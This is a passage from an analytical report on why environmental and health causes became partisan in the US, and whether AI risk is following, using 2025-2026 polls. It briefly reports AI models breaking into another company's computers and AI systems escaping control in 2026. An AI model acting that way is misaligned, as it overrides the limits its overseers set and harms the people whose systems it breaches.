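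The administration had campaigned hard for the treaty that autumn, while conservative think tanks campaigned against it. A team led by the psychologist Jon Krosnick surveyed Americans before and after the debate. The publicity made people more aware of the issue, but the overall shares who believed in global warming and wanted action hardly changed. Strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position, while strong Republicans moved away from it. A campaign about AI could likewise draw attention to the issue and widen the gap between the parties without increasing overall support.

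In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises other movements to build relationships in both parties, keep trying after a split begins, stay out of unrelated issues and avoid proposing badly designed bills. He also warns against learning too much from a single case.

A LessWrong reviewer thinks, in *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, that the report does not support its main claim. The reviewer found very little evidence in it that Republicans and conservative think tanks would have welcomed environmentalists in the early 1990s, and none that the movement had worked only with Democrats. The reviewer suggests instead that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were bound to clash because their interests were incompatible, and that the split came in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies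 that would seriously reduce the companies' profits.

A strong fossil fuel industry does not always split a country's parties over climate policy. Norway exports large amounts of oil and gas, yet in 2008 every party in its parliament except one signed a joint climate agreement. Australia, like the United States, has had both a strong industry and a party split. It exports coal, and its parties fought bitterly over a carbon price, which a Labor government introduced in 2012 and a conservative one repealed in 2014. Electoral systems may also matter. Norway's parties usually have to govern in coalitions, while American and Australian politics reward two large blocs for attacking each other.

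### Industry money and party cues

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap did much of the early research on organised opposition. In a 2000 paper, they analysed 224 documents on global warming from 14 conservative think tanks. The most common claims were that the science was highly uncertain and that action would damage the economy. The think tanks produced only a few such documents a year in the early 1990s, mostly from the George C. Marshall Institute, but the number grew quickly in 1996 and 1997 as the Kyoto talks approached. In 2003 McCright and Dunlap showed that after Republicans took control of Congress, its hearings included about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists. Industry paid for some of the opposition. The Global Climate Coalition, which fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded in 1989, spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political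 donations.

Sceptics wrote books too. Dunlap and two colleagues found 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that doubted the seriousness of environmental problems. More than 92 per cent had links to conservative think tanks.

Merkley and Stecula doubt that this campaign reached many voters directly. In their Breakthrough Institute essay, they report that people and groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25 per cent of news articles about it between 1984 and 2014. The share of coverage that featured politicians rose from about a quarter around the time of the Kyoto Protocol to more than half in 2014. Most of these politicians were Democrats, and at least 90 per cent of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans appeared less often and their messages were less consistent. While George W. Bush was president, under 20 per cent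 of Republican messages cast doubt on the science.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) conclude that Republican voters were reacting largely against Democrats. They call a signal from the opposing party an *out-party cue*. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls and compared the trend in climate scepticism with the party messages in the news. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic messages became more common. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans also became more sceptical after learning that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science.

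The experiment shows that a cue from the opposing party can repel people, but the polls are harder to interpret. Democrats were probably in the news most when they were proposing laws, and a proposal to make energy more expensive could repel Republicans whoever made it. The researchers studied large newspapers, the main television networks and Fox News, but not talk radio, where many conservatives heard about climate change. And if deniers appeared in even roughly a quarter of articles, regular readers would have come across them often.

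Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, presents evidence that conservatives learned to doubt climate change from political leaders and commentators. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical about climate change than those who did not, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party issue, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Tesler also found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. He found in a survey experiment that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming.

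The contrast with evolution suggests that cues influence people most on new and complicated subjects, where few have a religious or personal reason to resist them. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) similarly describes cues as shortcuts that people use when a subject is too technical to judge for themselves. Many voters will probably use them to form opinions about superintelligence too.

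Research on industry money and research on party cues may describe two parts of the same process. Merkley and Stecula accept that the organised campaign may have influenced Republican politicians. Those politicians could then have influenced voters who had never read a think tank's report. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analysed speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and found that the climate agenda in Congress also changed in response to news stories and outside events.

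### An Inconvenient Truth

Gore's first bestseller on the environment, *Earth in the Balance*, came out in January 1992, six months before he joined Clinton's ticket. In the vice-presidential debate, Dan Quayle cited a page of the book to argue that Gore wanted taxpayers to spend $100 billion on environmental programmes abroad, and President Bush mocked Gore as "Ozone Man".

The documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in May 2006, along with a book of the same name that reached the top of the *New York Times* paperback list. Nearly all the research is about the film, so the book's separate effect is hard to judge.

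Jessica Nolan (2010) surveyed some cinema-goers just before they saw the film and others just after. In a second study she showed it to students. In both studies, people who had seen the film knew more about the causes of global warming and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. But Cook (2016), summarising this research in *Ten years on*, notes that a follow-up a month later found little change in behaviour.

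Grant Jacobsen (2011) studied sales of *carbon offsets*, voluntary payments for projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50 per cent in areas within ten miles of a postcode where it was showing, relative to areas further away. The two kinds of area followed similar patterns at other times, which makes the film the most likely cause. There was little sign a year later that the new buyers had bought offsets again, so the effect was short-lived, as it was with the Pennsylvania students and their book about food.

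Whether the film divided the parties is a separate question. In the Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014), two long-standing critics of Gore's approach say that it did. They cite these gaps between Democrats and Republicans, in percentage points:

| Question | Pollster | Gap in 2006 | Gap in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worries a great deal or a fair amount | Gallup | 24 | 35 |
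| Human activity is the main cause of warming | Gallup | 36 | 41 |
| Human activity is causing warming | Pew | 26 | 31 |
| Warming is a very serious problem | Pew | 30 | 35 |

All four gaps grew, but they were already wide in 2006. Three of them widened by 5 points in two years, or 2.5 points a year. Between 2000 and 2017, the gap in the share of people who worry a great deal grew by 35 points, or about 2 points a year. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but only the gap in the first row of the table grew much faster than the long-term trend. Other events from 2006 to 2008, including a major UN climate report and a presidential election, could also have contributed to that faster growth.

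The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, also by Stecula and Merkley, reports that Gore featured in 57 per cent of Fox News stories on climate change in 2007, compared with 17 per cent in the leading newspapers. James Inhofe, the Senate's best-known climate change denier, featured in 1 per cent of the Fox stories. In 2006 about three-quarters of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of Gore. Fox News, which has a conservative audience, thus chose to represent the cause with someone its viewers already disliked. Opponents of campaigners on AI could likewise ignore the most trusted author and give airtime to the most annoying one.

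Researchers disagree about how much Gore contributed to the partisan split on climate change. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate opinion at Yale, thinks the film put off at least as many people as it engaged, because of a long-standing dislike of Gore. According to Cook, the sociologist Robert Brulle found that the film made the public see climate change as more urgent overall and that polarisation fell after its release. Brulle thought this should "close down forever" the idea that Gore caused the split. But his study tracked an index of national concern, which is poorly suited to measuring differences between parties, and the four gaps in the table are evidence against his finding on polarisation. His claim that the division between party leaders was the main cause of the split is better supported.

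So Gore probably somewhat worsened a division that was already well under way. Heninger suggests that he could have worked with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger or John McCain, but it is less clear that this would have helped. In 2008 Gore's own campaign group tried something similar with a television advertisement in which the Republican Newt Gingrich sat on a sofa beside Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House. Three years later, while running for president, Gingrich called appearing in it probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

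### Nuclear winter

The astronomer Carl Sagan had never held political office when he began to warn about the climatic effects of nuclear war. His television series *Cosmos* (1980) had made him perhaps the best-known scientist in America. On 30 October 1983 he wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine with a circulation of over 20 million, that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun and freeze the survivors. He and four colleagues published the scientific paper behind the article in *Science* nearly two months later. In many of their simulations of a large war, average light fell to a few per cent of normal and temperatures on land dropped to between −15 and −25 °C. Sagan also co-wrote a book for general readers, *The Cold and the Dark* (1984), with Paul Ehrlich and others.

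Sagan drew a specific policy from the science. In *Foreign Affairs* he argued that the danger might begin somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and that both superpowers, which then had tens of thousands, should cut their arsenals below that level. Reagan was building new weapons, and in March 1983 he had announced a missile defence plan that Sagan opposed. The warning therefore became part of a dispute in which the two sides had already formed.

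The first calculations of nuclear winter used a simple model with no winds or oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported that more realistic models produced much milder cooling. They judged the chance of a global apocalypse "vanishingly low", though they still thought ruined harvests could kill more people than the bombs. That autumn the physicist Russell Seitz attacked the theory in the conservative journal *The National Interest* as politics presented as science. The Marshall Institute, which three physicists founded in 1984 to support Reagan's missile defence, later became the main early source of climate scepticism, and some of the same people opposed the warnings about both nuclear winter and climate change.

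Sagan gave his critics another reason to doubt him in January 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests across South Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough, and the serious effects stayed near the Gulf. He later listed the prediction among his mistakes. Since 2007, newer models have again found that nuclear war could cause severe cooling that could last for years, even if the war were between India and Pakistan, though other scientists dispute how much smoke such a war would produce.

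The campaign partly succeeded. Reagan said in 1985 that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war could wipe out the earth as people knew it, and Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to act. But politicians could accept the science and still reject Sagan's policy, as the Pentagon did in 1985 when it told Congress that the risk of nuclear winter strengthened the case for missile defence. There is too little polling to show whether voters split by party over the theory.

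Sagan's case suggests that being trusted and non-partisan is not enough to protect an author from partisan opposition. He was famous, had expertise and was not seeking office, yet conservatives treated him as an opponent because his conclusion threatened a policy they cared about. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since nuclear weapons had divided politicians for decades before he spoke out.

### Two vaccines

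Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) to argue that how people first hear about a risk can determine whether it becomes a cultural quarrel. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, and parents might have objected to either vaccine as unnecessary for children.

In 1991 the federal government recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. Over the following years most states required it for school or nursery, and in many of them health officials added the requirement through routine procedures. Most parents first heard of the vaccine from a doctor. More than 90 per cent of children received it.

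The introduction of the HPV vaccine attracted much more attention. Regulators approved Merck's version in June 2006, at first only for girls and women. Merck then lobbied state legislatures to make it compulsory for schoolgirls, before a competitor could bring out its own vaccine. Legislators in about two dozen states introduced bills. In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered vaccination for girls entering the sixth grade, but the state's Republican-controlled legislature overturned his order within months. Religious conservatives objected that the state was overruling parents on a matter of sex. Only Virginia and the District of Columbia passed mandates at the time. By 2012 about a third of teenage girls had received all three doses.

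Kahan argues that if Merck had waited, health officials could have added the HPV vaccine quietly, as they had done with hepatitis B. An experiment with about 1,500 Americans, which he and colleagues published in 2010, supports part of this argument. Participants read arguments for and against HPV vaccination from invented experts whose photographs and book titles suggested conservative or liberal values. Participants disagreed most when each expert took the expected side. They disagreed less when a conservative-looking expert defended the vaccine and a liberal-looking one opposed it.

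But the two introductions differed in other ways. Babies see doctors more often than eleven-year-olds do, so the HPV vaccine would have had a slower start even without politics. The quarrel also did not follow party lines neatly. Perry's fiercest opponents were in his own party, and Michele Bachmann attacked him over the order when both ran for president in 2011. The dispute did no permanent damage either, since about 60 per cent of teenagers were up to date with the vaccine by 2023.

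Introducing a policy quietly does not protect it forever either. In December 2025, after vaccines in general had become a party issue, a federal advisory committee appointed by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. voted to stop recommending that every newborn get the hepatitis B vaccine. The example also has limited use for authors, because doctors had an established procedure for introducing a vaccine without a public campaign, whereas a book has to be talked about to have any effect.

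### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science. DuPont, the largest, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

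Reagan's government was divided over a treaty to protect the ozone layer. In 1987 newspapers reported that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative, and Hodel was widely ridiculed. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted international limits, and the president's economic advisers calculated that the benefit of fewer skin cancer deaths would far outweigh the cost. Reagan supported the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which countries agreed to in September 1987. The Senate approved it 83–0.

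The industry's interests had changed by then. DuPont backed international limits in 1986. CFCs provided only about 2 per cent of its revenue, it could expect to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would impose the same rules on its foreign competitors. In early 1988 three senators, two of them Republicans, reminded the company of its old promise, and weeks later it announced it would stop making CFCs altogether.

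In 1995 the Republican congressmen Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills to repeal or delay the American ban on CFCs, and a House committee heard from scientists who doubted the danger. The bills failed. Few companies had reason to support them, because they had already invested in substitutes. Republican politicians sent hostile cues on ozone, as they did on the climate, but without industry support these had little effect on policy.

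### Comparing the cases

The 1990 law on acid rain imposed large costs on coal companies and power stations. President Bush proposed it. The law let power companies trade permits, which lowered the cost and appealed to Republicans who liked markets.

| Case | Main messengers | Organised opposition | Cost to those it threatened | Party cues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution laws, around 1970 | Scientists, campaigners, politicians of both parties | Carmakers and other industries | High | Leaders of both parties in favour | Cross-party laws |
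| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Sagan and other scientists | Supporters of missile defence | A central defence policy at stake | Followed the existing quarrel over arms | Political attack; effect on voters unclear |
| Ozone, 1987 | Scientists | CFC makers, until about 1986 | Moderate, with substitutes to sell | Reagan and both parties in favour | Treaty, approved 83–0 |
| Acid rain, 1990 | Scientists, the Canadian government | Coal and power companies | High, eased by permit trading | Bush and most Democrats in favour | Cross-party law |
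| Hepatitis B vaccine, 1991 | Doctors and health officials | Very little | Low | Almost none | Routine for about three decades |
| Climate change, after about 1990 | Scientists, Gore | Fossil fuel companies and think tanks | Very high | Increasingly opposed | Deep party division |
| HPV vaccine, 2006–07 | Merck and state politicians | Religious conservatives | Low | Republicans divided among themselves | Most mandates failed |

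Party leaders' public positions best distinguish the causes that became partisan from those that did not. Measures that leaders of both parties supported became law even when they were expensive. But an issue on which party leaders publicly disagree is already close to being partisan, so it is more useful to ask why they disagreed. For climate change, the strongest candidate explanation is that an industry stood to lose its main product and had no substitute ready. Cost alone does not explain the other cases, however, since the laws on pollution and acid rain passed despite their high cost, and the HPV vaccine caused a quarrel although it cost its opponents almost nothing.

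The messenger's politics are a poorer guide to whether a cause becomes partisan. Gore's party affiliation probably made a bad situation worse, but having none did not protect Sagan. The scientists who warned about ozone were no more neutral than he was. Rowland campaigned openly for a ban on CFCs, but it helped that Reagan's own officials came to want one too.

Seven cases can't establish any of this firmly. The four explanations can be present or absent in sixteen combinations, and at least nine of those have no example here. The cases are also well-known American episodes rather than a representative sample, and they overlap in people and organisations. Date alone separates the successes from the other cases fairly well. The four clear successes all began between 1970 and 1991, while the fights over Kyoto and the HPV vaccine came after the parties had moved apart on many other subjects.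 An ozone treaty proposed in 2007 might well have failed for that reason.

AI resembles climate change in some ways and ozone depletion in others. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that AI safety measures would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to replace fossil fuels, and that many people in the AI industry admit the danger, whereas for decades few in the oil industry did. This comparison is fair for testing and incident reports, which companies could accept much as DuPont accepted limits on CFCs. They would find a ban on superintelligence harder to accept, because it would forbid the product that several of them are trying to build and leave them with no obvious substitute to sell.

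## Whether AI risk has become partisan, and why

In June 2025 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center asked American adults whether AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said it did (Anderson and Bishop 2025: *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). By autumn 2026 other pollsters were finding Democrats much more worried than Republicans. Democrats are clearly the more worried party now, but it is uncertain how much of the gap opened in 2026, because these pollsters did not repeat Pew's question.

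### The gap in autumn 2026

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a YouGov poll a few days earlier, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

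In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Politico's pollsters had asked 2,064 adults a similar question between 13 and 15 September, and grouped them by how they voted in the 2024 presidential election. *Poll* (2026), an article on the conservative news site The Blaze, gives those results.

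| View | Pollster, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| AI development should pause | Politico, September | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
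| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, September | 17% | 17% | None |

The pollsters asked these questions within a few weeks of one another, yet the gap ranges from nothing to 24 points. Its size depends a lot on where a pollster draws the line between worried and unworried people. In Politico's poll, equal shares on the left and right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the totals to 43 per cent on the left and 34 per cent on the right, a gap of 9 points. Adding those who saw a moderate risk as well brings them to 72 and 61 per cent, a gap of 11 points.

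Comparing figures from different polling organisations can suggest a false trend. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast, a gap of 9 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points four months later, probably because the two organisations recruited people differently and worded the question differently. The same comparison also shows the share of all Americans who thought AI was advancing too fast falling from 71 to 64 per cent. It is hard to believe that Americans became calmer about AI over a summer in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers.

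Pollsters also define Republicans and Democrats differently. Pew includes independents who lean towards a party, while Politico leaves out people who didn't vote in 2024. People with weak party ties may hold less partisan views, so a poll that includes them can show a smaller gap between the parties even if opinion hasn't changed.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

To measure a trend, a pollster must ask similar samples the same question over time, and Pew has the longest such series with results by party. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025. Republicans started out more worried, but their share fell from 59 per cent in 2023, 13 points above Democrats, to 50 per cent in 2025, one point below them.

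The parties were equally concerned in 2025 because their trends were crossing, so the finding isn't evidence of a stable agreement that something later broke. If each trend had continued at the same pace, Democrats would have led by roughly 8 or 10 points by autumn 2026 without any new cause. Opinion seldom moves in a straight line, but the projection shows why the 2025 result is a poor baseline for blaming a later event for the gap.

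A second series of polls is consistent with this. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it probably rose much less among Republicans.

The best evidence for 2026 is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults, one from February and March and the other from June and July. More than nine in ten people in the second survey had also taken part in the first.

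| Share who say | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Gap | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| They oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 39% | 18 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 | 41% | 36% | 5 |

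All three gaps narrowed slightly, but the changes could be due to chance, and the samples are too small to rule out a modest widening. Still, opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. This suggests that public anger about AI could grow quickly without dividing the parties further.

The second survey ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's revelations about AI systems that had escaped control and two months before Trump began calling the danger a hoax. It can't show whether the gap widened in September.

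National totals can hide opposite changes within the two parties. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, fear of losing control of AI barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026. This is evidence against a sudden national panic, but not against a partisan shift. In Pew's surveys, for example, a 9-point fall in Republican concern nearly cancelled out a 5-point rise among Democrats. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited in Pew's latest figures, which is also consistent with the parties' views either staying the same or moving apart.

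### Where the parties still agree

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say so. They also agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation, but limiting environmental damage mattered more to Democrats, and competing with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the week of Trump's posts, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that views of AI did not closely follow age or party.

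People can easily agree that humans should control AI, since agreeing doesn't commit them to supporting a law or giving anything up. The parties' supporters differ more about what to do. In Politico's poll, 44 per cent of Trump's voters wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue, while the left preferred a pause by 58 per cent to 28. More than half of Republicans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but in Annenberg's summer survey their support was 22 points lower than Democrats'.

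Democrats and Republicans differ more over whether AI will increase economic inequality than over whether it could cause extinction. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, a gap almost twice as large as the one on extinction. Majorities of both parties' supporters saw a high risk of mass job losses and of AI breaking into secure computer systems. Inequality was a partisan issue long before AI, so an author who presents AI mainly as a way for the rich to get richer probably gives Republicans more reason to object than one who writes about loss of control.

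Republicans are slightly more worried than Democrats about some AI harms. After the November elections, more than 75 per cent of Republicans and 69 per cent of Democrats in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026).

By 2017, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change had reached 49 points. The gap on AI risk is noticeable but much smaller.

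### Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, just after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower AI development, Trump published six posts on his social network. In them, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reports that he attacked Amodei in particular and asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would bankrupt them.

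Trump also linked the warning to the Democrats. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* reproduces a post in which he attributed the "AI Hoax" to "the Radical Left Dumocrats". Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes another, in which he said that people who warn that AI will destroy the world and object to data centres are the same ones who warned about climate change. A Republican who had never thought about superintelligence could conclude from these posts that the warning came from Democrats and resembled the earlier dispute over climate change.

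Other Republican leaders supported Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Johnson's version leaves room for smaller dangers and is easier to defend than Trump's. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Vice President J.D. Vance had also rejected calls for tighter government control. But later that month Trump met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He dismissed the danger but was willing to endorse safeguards that the companies would run, at least in name.

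Trump called the warning a Democratic plot, even though none of the three executives who had prompted the posts was a Democratic politician and Musk, the election's largest donor, gave mainly to Republicans. Being non-partisan would not fully protect an author either, because a party leader can link an argument to a party regardless of who made it.

The posts' effect on public opinion is less clear. AP-NORC, YouGov and ABC News all polled after 14 September, so the gaps they found between the parties could partly reflect the posts. But Republicans' concern had already fallen by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, before the posts. Amodei's essay, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who said AI could kill everyone, and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence were also in the news in the same two weeks as Trump's reply. To isolate the posts' effect, a pollster would have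 needed to ask the same question just before and just after them and compare the parties. Politico interviewed people before and after the posts, but its published results don't separate the responses by day.

Whether or not the posts persuaded some Republicans, most still thought two weeks later that AI was developing too fast. The Blaze, whose readers are mostly conservative, said on 17 September that both sides had the same fear. Voters do not see Trump as an authority on the subject either. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI, and that only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. Democrats had no more faith in their own party. Among all adults, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent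 the Republicans and 39 per cent neither.

Party cues work best when supporters trust their leaders on the subject, so this is a reason to expect Trump to sway opinion less on AI than on, say, immigration. That might change, since Republicans' views on global warming took more than a decade to diverge as far as they have from Democrats', and the last of these polls took place only weeks after his posts.

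### Sanders and Bannon

The strongest political opponents of superintelligence come from both the left and the right. Sanders, a socialist, introduced the Senate bill to ban it. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who agrees with Sanders on few other questions in American politics, signed the October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition.

They reach this position for similar reasons, since both distrust very rich men who answer to nobody. That gives their alliance some basis beyond a shared fear of extinction. Republican voters are also divided, and in Politico's poll they split almost evenly between pausing AI development and continuing it. Bannon therefore speaks for a large group that Trump ignores in his posts.

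But Bannon has no vote in Congress, while Trump can veto a bill. Republicans who follow both men heard opposite messages from them in September 2026, and Trump's reached many more people. The pairing is good evidence that a person can hold strong right-wing views and still fear superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that the issue will stay out of party politics, because Republican legislators care less about what a few outspoken people on the right believe than about what the president and their donors want.

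### Power, companies and daily experience

The reversal in Pew's polling may have happened because people worry less about AI when their own side runs the government. Republicans were the more worried party in 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president. By June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, they no longer were. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. A CBS News poll also found that Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

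This would account for much of the fall in Republican concern. It doesn't account for the 15-point rise in Democratic concern between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the heavy news coverage of it, is a more likely cause. Pew's figures on trust also cover a single month, so they can't show that trust moved from one party's supporters to the other's when the presidency changed hands. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink or reverse after a Democrat next wins the White House. If the gap persists, the disagreement will have become attached to the parties themselves, as it did with climate change.

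Distrust of foreign regulators is a problem for anyone who wants an AI treaty. A third of Republicans trust the European Union to regulate AI, while 81 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of Democrats distrust China. An agreement that relied on foreign regulators would initially face more opposition among Republicans, even if they feared superintelligence.

Technology companies also came to look more Republican. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in the 2026 campaign the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. Democrats who already disliked these donors had a new reason to distrust their products. But the Republicans are allied with one group of investors rather than the whole industry. Anthropic, the most visible funder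 of the push for stricter rules, also sells AI, and Trump targeted it in September.

The timing only loosely supports company money as an explanation for the partisan divide. Most of the money arrived in 2026, but the partisan gaps in the Annenberg surveys did not grow between spring and summer of that year. Money may matter more by influencing politicians than by influencing voters directly. A Republican in Congress who depends on donors opposed to regulation has a reason to repeat Trump's position, and voters might hear it for years afterwards.

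Experience of AI at work explains very little of the gap. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which draws on Gallup surveys of workers, found that 27.8 per cent of Democrats and 22.5 per cent of Republicans used AI in their jobs at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025. The difference disappeared after controls for education, industry and occupation. About 14 per cent of Democrats and 13 per cent of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years. By contrast, Annenberg found that 35 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans were worried in early 2026 about losing work or hours to AI. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different groups of people, but it raises the possibility that supporters of the two parties consider job loss about equally likely but worry about it to different degrees.

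The break-ins and escapes of 2026 gave people in both parties reason for alarm, and they alarmed conservatives as well as liberals in the focus groups that Engagious ran in August. The incidents could still have widened the partisan gap if Democrats took them as confirmation of their fears while Republicans heard their president explain them away. The available polls can't show whether this happened or whether Democrats were just following the news more closely.

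Data centres give people local reasons to worry about AI, such as electricity bills, water and noise. These have little to do with superintelligence, but Trump attacked complaints about both in the same sentence. Most Republicans had already come to oppose data centres near their homes, so linking the two may have lost him more support than it gained. If most Republicans had supported local data centres, the link might have made AI risk more partisan.

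All of this evidence comes from the United States. The partisan split may be wider there than elsewhere, as it is on climate change, because Trump's posts, American campaign finance and the two-party contest are specific to American politics. A 20-point gap there gives little reason to expect the same gap in Britain or Japan.

### Whether any book contributed

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, too late to have caused some of the changes people might blame on it. By then, Republicans in Pew's surveys were already no longer more concerned about AI than Democrats. YouGov (2025) had also found that the share of Americans concerned that AI could end the human race rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June of that year. Advance publicity for the book could have reached a few enthusiasts during those months, but not enough people to move a national poll.

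The book could still have contributed to the partisan gap a year later. To do so directly, it would have had to persuade many more Democrats than Republicans, or make Republicans react against its argument. These polls show neither, and their published results do not compare people who have read a book on AI with people who haven't. Since the book has too few readers to move a national poll, any effect must have come mostly through politicians and the press.

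If the book made AI risk more partisan, it most likely did so through Sanders, who had met the book's authors before he proposed a ban close to theirs. Some Republicans may have decided the cause was not for them because a famous left-wing senator had proposed the bill. But Trump mainly attacked Amodei and Democrats in general, and his administration had opposed regulation long before the bill. Without the book, he would still have had Amodei's essay to respond to.

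*Code Red* is a better test of whether a partisan book can divide readers, because Hall wrote this bestseller for one side. It claims that the left is turning AI into a weapon, and readers who believe that should worry more about AI. But the polls show Republicans worrying less than Democrats, so the book's main message doesn't explain the gap.

Hall might have had a subtler effect. A reader who comes to see AI as a fight between left and right may worry more about biased chatbots and be less willing to believe liberals who warn of extinction. Hall also treats AI as a race with China, which is one of Trump's reasons for refusing to slow down. An experiment could test this by giving some conservatives a chapter of *Code Red* and others an unrelated text, then asking how much they feared loss of control and what they thought of a treaty. Without evidence of that kind, nothing links *Code Red*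 or any other book to the gap. The earlier change in Pew's results, the change of president and Trump's posts are all better explanations.

### The 2026 midterms

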